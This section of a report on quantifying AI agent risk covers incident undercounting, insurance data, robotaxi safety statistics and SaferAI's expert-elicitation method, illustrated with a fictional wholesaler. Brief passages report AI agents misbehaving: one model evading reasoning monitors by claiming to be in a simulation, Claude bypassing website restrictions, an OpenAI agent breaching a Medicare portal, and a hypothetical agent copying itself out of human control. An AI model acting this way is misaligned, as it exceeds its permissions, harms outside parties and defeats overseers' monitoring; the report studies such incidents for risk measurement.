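### How many incidents a search misses

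The wide search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that finds 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. At that detection rate, finding four incidents would suggest a total of eight or nine.

Analysts can compare two searches to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose one of Marlow's clerks finds 12 wrong payments in the records and another finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second clerk found 8 of the first clerk's 12, or two-thirds. If the second clerk also found two-thirds of all wrong payments, those 10 are two-thirds of the total, which is 15. Together the clerks found 14 different wrong payments, so they probably missed one.

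The same calculation for Anthropic gives four incidents in total and none missed. It assumes that the searches were independent, but both relied on AI to read transcripts, and staff already knew about the four incidents when they ran the wide search. Both searches may have missed the same kinds of incident. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless.

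Marlow can measure its detection rate more directly by planting known errors. If it adds 50 invented wrong payments to a copy of its records and the search finds 40 of them, the search catches about 80% of errors. If the search also finds 12 real wrong payments, Marlow can estimate that there are about 15 in total. For this estimate to hold, the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

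A search also misses incidents that fall outside its criteria. Anthropic was looking for incidents as serious as the first four. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use. An organisation whose website received one of those forms might well consider that an incident.

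The cause assigned to an incident can also change after the incident has been counted. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that misalignment was involved, so a count of misalignment incidents would have risen from zero to three without any new incidents. Anthropic also said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures can be.

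### OpenAI's cases and the Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cases show that these kinds of misbehaviour occur, and Marlow could check its list of scenarios against them. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because they don't include the number of tasks the agents performed.

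OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs in a single simulation, so 19 real cases across all its agents are unlikely to be a complete count. A developer that publishes more than its competitors will look less safe in any database that relies on such disclosures. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) follows a series of announcements by AI companies over the preceding months. The announcements may have come close together partly because companies searched their records after seeing what others had found.

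In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A count of known breaches of Australian government systems made in July would therefore not have included it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

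Delays in finding and reporting incidents make recent months look safer than they were. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. The agents may have improved after that, or later cases may not have come out yet. The second explanation is at least plausible, because one breach took about three months to reach the government and one Anthropic incident took about seven months to find.

Insurers use past reporting delays to estimate how many losses have happened but have not yet been claimed, which they call "incurred but not reported" losses. If 40% of Marlow's suppliers complain within a month of a missing payment, four complaints about last month's payments suggest that about ten went wrong. Marlow needs about a year of complaints to learn its own delays. Nobody has published enough cases of breaches by AI agents to estimate the delays for those.

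### What insurers know

In principle, insurers should have better data than any public database. They know how many policies they have sold, their contracts define what counts as a loss, and customers have a strong financial reason to report losses. But a company won't claim for losses smaller than its deductible, the part of each loss it must bear itself. With a $10,000 deductible, none of Marlow's $500 duplicate payments would appear in its insurer's files.

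Claims involving agents are also hard to identify. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI. Some claims for these losses are probably filed under other headings. Allianz Commercial warned in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). If Marlow's agent sent $5 million to a fraudster, the insurer might record a payment fraud without noting that an agent made the transfer.

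The insurance industry therefore relies partly on the same public records as everyone else. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses these records along with insurers' regulatory filings. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) gives the main figures. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

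That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of every other kind. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that deploy AI rarely appear in the data. Their losses may be undercounted, since a deepfake of a politician is public and a copyright suit appears in court records, but a wrong payment is recorded only in the books of two companies and a bank.

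In another count, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of them. The two counts differ almost threefold in size and also differ on what most of the lawsuits concern, so their compilers must have defined or found relevant cases differently.

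Agreement between sources can also be misleading when they share data. *Growing number of AI incidents*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, draws on the AI Incident Database and an AI litigation database, so the rising trend it reports does not independently confirm the trends in those databases.

Surveys of insurance professionals can make losses seem more common than they are, because each respondent may have many clients. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. If each respondent had 100 clients and all clients were equally at risk, a loss rate of only about 0.2% of clients would produce this result.

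### Policies written for human attackers

Cyber insurance usually pays after a security event, such as a hacker breaking into a server, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. In an example from Claims Journal, a company asks an agent to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access when the agent starts work.

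The forged change of bank details at Marlow involves a human criminal and resembles frauds that insurers already know. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has extended its cover to fraudulent transfer instructions, including those that use deepfakes. The price leak and the corrupted supplier record are harder to classify because neither involves an attack.

RAND sorts insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and the largest group, whose policies do not mention them. Rosanes reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from this "silent" cover. Its publisher, AIUC, certifies and insures agents, so it would benefit if customers bought dedicated policies. Munich Re, Armilla and several others sell express cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of what insurers offer, notes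 that cover under Armilla's AI liability policy, launched in April 2025, rose to $25 million in January 2026.

Since January 2026, a standard form from the insurance-data company Verisk has made it easier for insurers to exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Verisk's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers use this one. The insurer Berkley filed a specialty exclusion that applies to practically every use of AI. Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying existing wording rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal, although some are discussing exclusions for a single model failure that affects many customers at once.

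Changes in coverage alter the claims record. If insurers stop paying for a kind of loss in January, claims for it will fall in February even if the losses continue. Marlow should therefore check what the policies covered before taking a drop in claims as evidence of safer agents.

### Why a price is not a measured risk

An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the probability of a loss, but it also has to cover the insurer's expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty. If Marlow can insure against the $5 million fraud for $200,000 a year, dividing the premium by the loss gives 4%, but the insurer's own estimate may be lower. An insurer that put the chance at 2% and doubled the expected loss to cover everything else would charge $200,000, and so would one that put the chance at 3.5% and added $25,000.

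At best, 4% is an upper bound on a profit-seeking insurer's own estimate. That estimate could be higher if the insurer underpriced a new product to win customers, or charged less because it expected an exclusion to defeat many claims. With silent cover, the insurer may have charged nothing for the agent because it never considered the risk.

Companies that buy insurance also differ from those that don't. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, firms that used generative AI extensively or had already experienced serious incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. Claims from these customers could overstate the risk for an average company. Insurers also know less than their customers about how an agent is set up, which gives them a reason to charge extra.

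A customer's past incidents are a poor guide to its risk. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness* that a clean record may reflect the quality of a company's monitoring more than its security. Suppose two wholesalers each make 20 wrong payments a year. One checks every supplier's statement and finds 18, while the other waits for complaints and finds four. An insurer that based its premiums on reported incidents would charge the more careful wholesaler a higher premium.

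Shared models cause a deeper problem for pooled data. If a thousand companies each had an independent 2% chance of a fraud each year, an insurer would see about 20 frauds a year and could soon estimate the rate. If they all used the same model and a single flaw exposed all of them at once, there might instead be a 2% chance each year of a thousand frauds and a 98% chance of none. The average would be the same, but the insurer would probably see no claims for decades. RAND lists dependence on common models as one way AI losses can accumulate across customers.

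The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already cover much of it and that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of express cover. They may be right about the market, but a thriving market would not by itself mean that anyone had measured the risk, because insurers can sell a product profitably for years while relying on judgement, limits and exclusions.

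### What robotaxis have that agents lack

Estimates are much better for robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, because all four parts of the formula are available. The companies know how many miles their cars have driven. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required them to report crashes in which the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Police records provide crash rates for human drivers on the same kinds of road.

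In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it matched that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

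Researchers have since made progress by studying harms more common than deaths. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with human driving in the same cities. Their peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. The 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. The paper also found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so the study could not determine whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

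The comparison needed a correction for unreported crashes, which would otherwise have made human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, while Waymo has to report its own. If police records showed two injury crashes per million miles, the true human rate would be about 2.9.

Waymo employees wrote the paper, and its benchmark, the average human driver, is debatable because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims provide a partial check. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Swiss Re and Waymo, counted nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. At human rates, there would have been about 78 and 26. Waymo's cars also had far fewer claims than recent human-driven models. Insurance data measure risk in this case because Swiss Re had both the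 claims and the miles for very many human drivers.

No unit works as well as a mile for agents in general. A task at Marlow has little in common with a task at a hospital, and neither organization has to report its agent's failures. For a narrow job such as paying invoices, though, Marlow could make a similar comparison itself. It could check 5,000 of the agent's payments against suppliers' statements, then do the same for 5,000 payments its clerks made before it deployed the agent. Using the clerks' recorded errors instead would repeat the mistake of relying on police reports, because nobody looked for errors that suppliers didn't mention.

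If the audit found four wrong payments by the agent and nine by the clerks, Marlow couldn't be confident that the agent was better. Two equally accurate groups would produce a result at least that favourable to the agent about 13% of the time. An audit ten times as large that found forty wrong payments by the agent and ninety by the clerks would leave almost no doubt. Neither audit would settle the question of fraud, because only about 20 forged changes of bank details arrive each year. For that, Marlow would need other companies' figures for how many forgeries their agents received and how many succeeded.

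## Using expert judgement and scenario models where data are missing

Marlow has no figures from other companies on how many forgeries fool an agent, so it has to ask people who know about payment fraud. It could ask them directly how likely a $5 million fraud is in the next year, or it could split the fraud into parts, ask about each part and calculate the total. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has published a detailed method for the second approach.

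### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed the method by studying cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists produce 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, mostly familiar from past attacks, and likely to change with AI.
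2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who don't use AI. This baseline draws on past attacks, and an expert reviews it.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
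6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

For each scenario, the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts find it easier to estimate the probability of each step in an attack than of the whole attack, and their answers show which step stops most attacks. But a list of steps describes only one route, and real attackers may take another. An expert who directly estimates how often a government hacker gets into a network can draw on every break-in they know of, including those that used methods missing from the list. Experts may also have different attacks in mind as they estimate the steps, and multiplying their estimates then gives a probability that doesn't match any real attack.

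The researchers tested whether the review in step three would catch errors by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they gave a reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one model.

Step five depends most on judgement because nobody has data that directly link success on a benchmark task to success in a crime. Experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves one benchmark task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write working malware, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

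In the last step, a computer draws a value for each number from the range the experts gave, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Marlow can do a small version by hand. Its event tree had 20 forgeries a year, an agent that accepts one in 50 and a clerk who misses one in 20, which gave 0.02 frauds a year. Suppose experts think that the agent's rate is equally likely to be 0.5%, 2% or 8%, and the clerk's 1.25%, 5% or 20%. These are the expected frauds per year:

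| | Clerk misses 1.25% | Clerk misses 5% | Clerk misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts 0.5% | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Agent accepts 2% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Agent accepts 8% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The average of the nine results is about 0.061, three times the result from the middle values. At $5 million per fraud, the expected loss is about $306,000 a year instead of $100,000. Multiplying the best guesses underestimates the average when the ranges stretch further upwards than downwards, as these do.

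### How to ask experts

SaferAI collects its estimates with a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises theirs alone, and the organisers combine the revised answers. Answering alone first keeps the most senior person from influencing the others' first answers.

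For each question, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. A fraud investigator might tell Marlow that its agent would accept between 0.5% and 8% of forgeries, most likely 2%, and that she is 80% confident in that range. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes a shorter format with three numbers, in which the organisers usually set the confidence level in advance. The four-number format lets experts choose their own level, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

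The World Health Organization used another procedure, Cooke's classical model, to estimate how much illness comes from contaminated food. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains that this procedure also tests the experts with "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn later. Experts whose ranges reliably contain the true answers get more weight.

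Marlow could ask its experts ten questions it can answer from its records, such as how many suppliers changed banks last year, and have them give a 90% range for each answer. An expert whose 90% ranges were accurate would capture five or fewer of the ten answers only about once in 600 such tests. If an expert scored that low, Marlow would have good reason to widen that person's ranges or give them less weight. SaferAI's simulation gives all experts equal weight.

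The two procedures also treat disagreement differently. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for a childbirth injury, criticises the Delphi family of methods, which includes IDEA, for forcing experts to agree. That criticism applies less to SaferAI's version, because the experts give their final answers separately. The simulation also keeps each expert's estimates together, so a pessimist's high figures for one step are combined with the same person's high figures for the next.

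### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur gets into a company's mailbox and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice, much as in Marlow's payment scenario. In the most advanced, a government steals weapon designs. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, sorted into 14 tactics. Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.

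Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, ten at each of five levels of AI capability, and then revise them after a discussion. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

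In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher for attackers with the best AI of October 2025 than for attackers without AI. The invoice fraud scenario had the largest proportional increase. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI helps attackers research victims and write personalised emails. But neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, so this result is extrapolated from hacking skill. No single factor, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, explained most of the increase across scenarios.

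Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's output included the argument that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from the model's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed the highest values and so lowered the average. Marlow would lower its own average in the same way if it deleted the last row and column of its table.

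The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison, because both the human experts and the language model estimated it:

- For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away.
- For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower.
- The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large.

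The method multiplies the parts together, so moderate differences in them can produce a large difference in the total. If the language model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each half the human estimates, its total would be one-eighth of the human total.

The language model also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, although the researchers had told it that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for a quantity that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. The width of the experts' ranges did not consistently indicate how reliable their answers were. Some experts' answers were usually far from the group's average when their ranges were wide, but for other experts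 the two were almost unrelated.

Agreement between people and a language model would not prove either right, since nobody knows the true values. Marlow could use a language model to draft estimates for all 40 of its scenarios and save its human experts for the few that affect a decision. Marlow should be especially careful with quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber study.

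### Harm without an attacker

All nine models describe people who misuse AI. An agent can also cause harm when nobody intends any, as in Marlow's data scenario, where it sends one supplier's price agreement to a competitor. The structure of the calculation still works, but its contents have to change:

| Part of the model | Criminal who uses AI | Marlow's agent leaks prices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting events | Attackers × attempts per year | 2,000 requests for price agreements a year |
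| Steps | The attacker gets in, spreads through the network and encrypts the data | The agent opens the wrong record (1 in 500), and the recipient uses the prices (1 in 4) |
| Baseline | The same crime without AI | Leaks by Marlow's former clerks |
| Indicator | What the AI is able to do | What the agent tends to do |

With these invented figures, Marlow should expect one harmful leak a year (2,000 × 1/500 × 1/4).

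The indicator is the hardest part to replace. A hacking benchmark measures an agent's ability to do what a criminal intends. For an unprompted harm, Marlow needs to know how often the agent does the wrong thing when it could do the right one. Representative tests and replays measure this better than benchmarks of skill. Greater ability can also raise or lower the risk. A better model might open the wrong record less often but be better at finding a way around a blocked payment.

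Former clerks occasionally leaked prices, which gives a baseline for leaks by an AI agent, but there is no human baseline for an agent copying itself to another company's server. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline without AI makes little sense for scenarios where an AI system escapes human control. They expected their method to extend to such scenarios but had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. SaferAI has since said it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

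The steps may also depend on each other more strongly. A clerk's chance of noticing a mistake doesn't usually depend on why the agent made it. But if the agent is trying to get a payment through, it may word its note to the clerk to avoid questions, and the same cause then defeats both safeguards.

### When the steps depend on each other

Suppose a fraud requires five steps to succeed, and experts give each step a 10% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. The same five estimates can therefore produce overall probabilities that differ by a factor of 10,000.

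A more realistic case is closer to the higher figure than one might expect. Suppose a tenth of forgeries come from a skilled gang that succeeds at each step 82% of the time, and the rest come from amateurs who succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 10%, but the chance that a forgery gets through all five is 3.7%, or about 1 in 27, and nearly all the successful ones come from the gang.

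Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, warns that assuming independence may greatly understate the chance of failure. For example, a flood or earthquake can disable a system and its backup together. For AI, the common cause may be the model itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, note that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. They say the assumption of independence is rarely justified, though most current risk models make it.

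A Bayesian network can represent a common cause directly. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one box to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Marlow would draw a box for the sender's skill, with arrows to all five steps. Before a forgery arrives, the chance that its sender is skilled is 10%. If the forgery gets through the first step, that chance rises to 82% by Bayes' theorem, and the chance of success at the second step rises from 10% to 68%.

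SaferAI's simulation uses a simple Bayesian network. Its experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded, which captures some of the dependence between steps if they remember to raise their estimates. The network omits other connections, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it starts to work. Jackson and some of the same co-authors had earlier proposed larger networks that describe the whole system, including its defences, to calculate the chance that a threat exceeds a regulator's limit. These networks can also incorporate new evidence, such as a test result or a reported attack.

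A network requires someone to supply more numbers. Marlow needs five probabilities for five independent steps, but 11 when the sender's skill is included: the share of skilled senders and two success rates for each step. A full table for an outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Where data are scarce, most of these would be guesses, and the added uncertainty could outweigh the benefit. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they need extensions to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

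For Marlow, one shared cause is probably worth adding because it changes the answer by a factor of thousands. A tenth or eleventh is harder to justify unless Marlow has records it can use to estimate the effect.

### How accurate experts are

Calibration measures whether people are right as often as they expect to be. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts answered four questions, giving a range for each that they were 75% confident contained the true answer. Calibrated experts would have captured three of the four answers on average, but these experts captured 1.8. Non-experts captured 0.5, and non-experts who were good with numbers captured 0.7.

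Expertise clearly helped, but the experts' 75% ranges contained the truth only about 46% of the time. All four questions concerned the same pandemic, so one unexpected development could have made several answers wrong, and the study cannot establish a general error rate. Still, the result is consistent with *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, which notes that scientific experts often misjudge uncertain outcomes in systematic ways. The World Health Organization used seed questions for this reason.

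There is no comparable record for forecasts of harm from AI agents. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on general questions, might partly replace specialists. Some participants in the 2026 workshop thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, but others doubted that they could on highly technical ones. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, could help settle this disagreement, but Jackson and colleagues note that it had not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

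Where data are missing, there are surveys of what experts believe. MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

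These percentages are averages, which can hide very different opinions. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. An average of 10% for "catastrophic" could mean that every expert gave it 10 points, or that nine in ten gave it 2 and the rest gave it 82. In the second case, a decision-maker would want to know what the minority had seen or assumed.

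The survey's averages also don't show how much the risks overlap, so they can't be combined into a single probability of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the other six had 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. If a single event accounted for all the catastrophes, it would be 10%. The risks partly overlap, so the answer for those inputs would lie somewhere between these two figures.

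Another summary in the survey, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, scores the five severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by likelihood, which can hide the chance of a catastrophe. In its worked example, a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe scores 2.55. A risk that is 45% likely to be minor and 55% likely to be substantial gets the same score, though it has no chance of catastrophe. Marlow's managers can use the survey to look for kinds of harm they have missed, but it contains no rate they could apply to an invoice agent.

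### The dispute over quantification

There are still reasons to calculate a number even if experts are overconfident and a model's structure can change its answer ten-thousandfold. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers expose assumptions that words leave vague. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber losses by ten and losses stay flat, reviewers know the model is wrong and can look for the mistake. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Paté-Cornell adds that verbal ratings often mix facts with the preferences of whoever gives them, and make risks hard to compare.

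Supporters often cite the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published in 1975. It was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. It identified seemingly minor faults as major contributors to the danger, while regulators had concentrated on spectacular failures. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant developed from such minor faults. The NRC later set a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core of less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor.

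Critics point out that the NRC partially rejected the study's findings in 1979. They argue that guessed inputs produce false precision, because a total such as "$306,000 a year" looks like a measurement even when it comes from nine combinations of guesses. The nuclear analysts also had better evidence than AI modellers do, since, as Paté-Cornell notes, they could draw on experience with similar reactors in US Navy submarines. This history gives stronger support for using such models to find weak points than for trusting their totals.

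Some critics also object to splitting the estimate into steps. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers have already decided for them. A fixed list of steps can also leave out the most important factors, such as criminals switching to whatever pays best or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. Some critics would therefore ask experts for the total directly and use the estimates for individual steps only as background.

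SaferAI's researchers reply that experts who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A single total also doesn't show which safeguard to improve. The researchers concede that they have not tested whether their method gives more accurate totals, and would like to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them. Marlow can collect both with little extra work by asking its fraud experts for the total before showing them the steps. If the experts say 10% a year and the steps imply 2%, Marlow has reason to look for a missing route or a shared cause.

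How much precision Marlow needs depends on the decision. In its table of nine combinations, the expected loss ranges from $6,250 to $1.6 million a year. If phoning suppliers before every first payment to a new account cost $5,000 a year and prevented 90% of these frauds, it would be worth the money in all nine cases. An insurance policy costing $200,000 a year would cost less than the expected loss in only three. The rough model is therefore enough to justify the phone calls, but Marlow would need more precise estimates to decide on the insurance.

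### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

The biggest open problem at the workshop was validation. Flood models can be checked against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Jackson and colleagues report that participants suggested some partial checks but did not resolve the problem.

One way to check a scenario model is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling an estimate barely affects the total, an error in that estimate matters little. This can show which inputs the result is most sensitive to, but a model whose result barely changes can still be wrong. Another way is to test individual parts of the model by experiment. For example, researchers can give novice hackers a task with and without an AI assistant and compare the difference in performance with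 what the experts predicted.

Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. Many doubted that the available data justified complex models, and warned that more detail could create a false sense of accuracy. They also did not agree on which type of diagram suits which risk. The emerging view was that the field should use several models built on different assumptions. If the models rank the same safeguard first, a decision-maker can have more confidence in choosing it, even if their totals differ widely, though the rankings could also match because the models share a mistaken assumption.

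The results of existing models, like the total for Marlow's 40 scenarios, may work best as lower bounds. The models are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe enough.

Using language models to estimate risk can be circular, since they may share the weaknesses of the systems they are assessing. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought it should be revised when the evidence changes, without waiting for a fixed date. At Marlow, a new version of the agent's model or a new kind of forgery would be such a change. The company should record the reason for each estimate so that it knows which ones to revise.

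Marlow can validate its estimates more easily than someone modelling a catastrophe, because it can test most of the parts. Suppose its experts say the clerk misses one in 20 of the forgeries that fool the agent. Marlow can put 60 such forgeries into the clerk's ordinary afternoon review, with the payments disabled. If the clerk misses 15, the rate is about one in four, and the expected number of frauds rises from 0.02 to 0.1 a year.

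## Estimating and limiting the size of the harm

Marlow now has ways to estimate how often its agent will pay the wrong account or accept a forgery. To calculate an expected loss, it also needs to know what each event would cost and who would bear the cost. Suppose Marlow owes a small supplier $20,000 and the agent sends the money to a stranger's account.

### What the loss includes

The direct loss is the part of the $20,000 that nobody recovers. If the bank could recover 80% of a wrong payment on the first day but only 10% after a month, the same mistake would cost $4,000 or $18,000, depending on when someone noticed it. Marlow also has to pay to fix the mistake, including the staff time spent tracing the money. On a $50 invoice, three hours of a clerk's time would cost more than the lost payment.

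Time to detection matters most when the harm keeps growing. A forged change of bank details that diverts $25,000 a day would cost Marlow $75,000 if it finds out after three days and $750,000 after thirty. Other harms are complete at once. When the agent emails a price agreement to a competitor, noticing within a minute doesn't help much. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's impact. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to another company.

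The supplier also has losses, such as overdraft interest. Marlow counts these separately because it can reduce its own losses by increasing the supplier's, for example by refusing to pay the supplier until the bank recovers the money.

Some harms have no agreed dollar value, such as the distress of a bookkeeper whom the agent wrongly accuses of fraud. It is clearer to describe such harms directly, by recording the number of people affected, the days they went without pay, and whether the harm can be reversed. If Marlow assigned them a dollar value instead, its managers would see a total without knowing how much of it depended on the value chosen.

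### A scale for unlike harms

An ordinal scale ranks harms in order of seriousness without measuring the distance between them. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, offer one for organisations working on MAP 5.1. They took it almost unchanged from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems:

| Level | Effect | Examples |
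|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | None given |
| Low | Limited | The organisation works noticeably less well; minor financial loss; minor harm to people |
| Moderate | Serious | The organisation works much less well; significant financial loss; significant harm to people, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The organisation can't perform a main function; major financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
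| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | Any combination of the above |

Assessors use the scale to rate harm to the organisation, other organisations, individuals and society. Barrett and colleagues added factors that could make a harm catastrophic for society, such as failures that disrupt many essential services at once. They also tell assessors to keep severe scenarios on the list even when nobody can yet measure their size.

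The scale is useful for sorting Marlow's 40 scenarios and choosing which to study further. It also lets Marlow compare a missed payroll with a leaked price list without putting a dollar value on either. But the levels have no fixed size, so Marlow can't add them, average them, or multiply them by a probability to get an expected loss. Three moderate harms might be much less serious than one high harm, or worse. A $50,000 loss might also be minor for Marlow but ruinous for a supplier with four employees, so Marlow should rate each scenario once for every party it affects.

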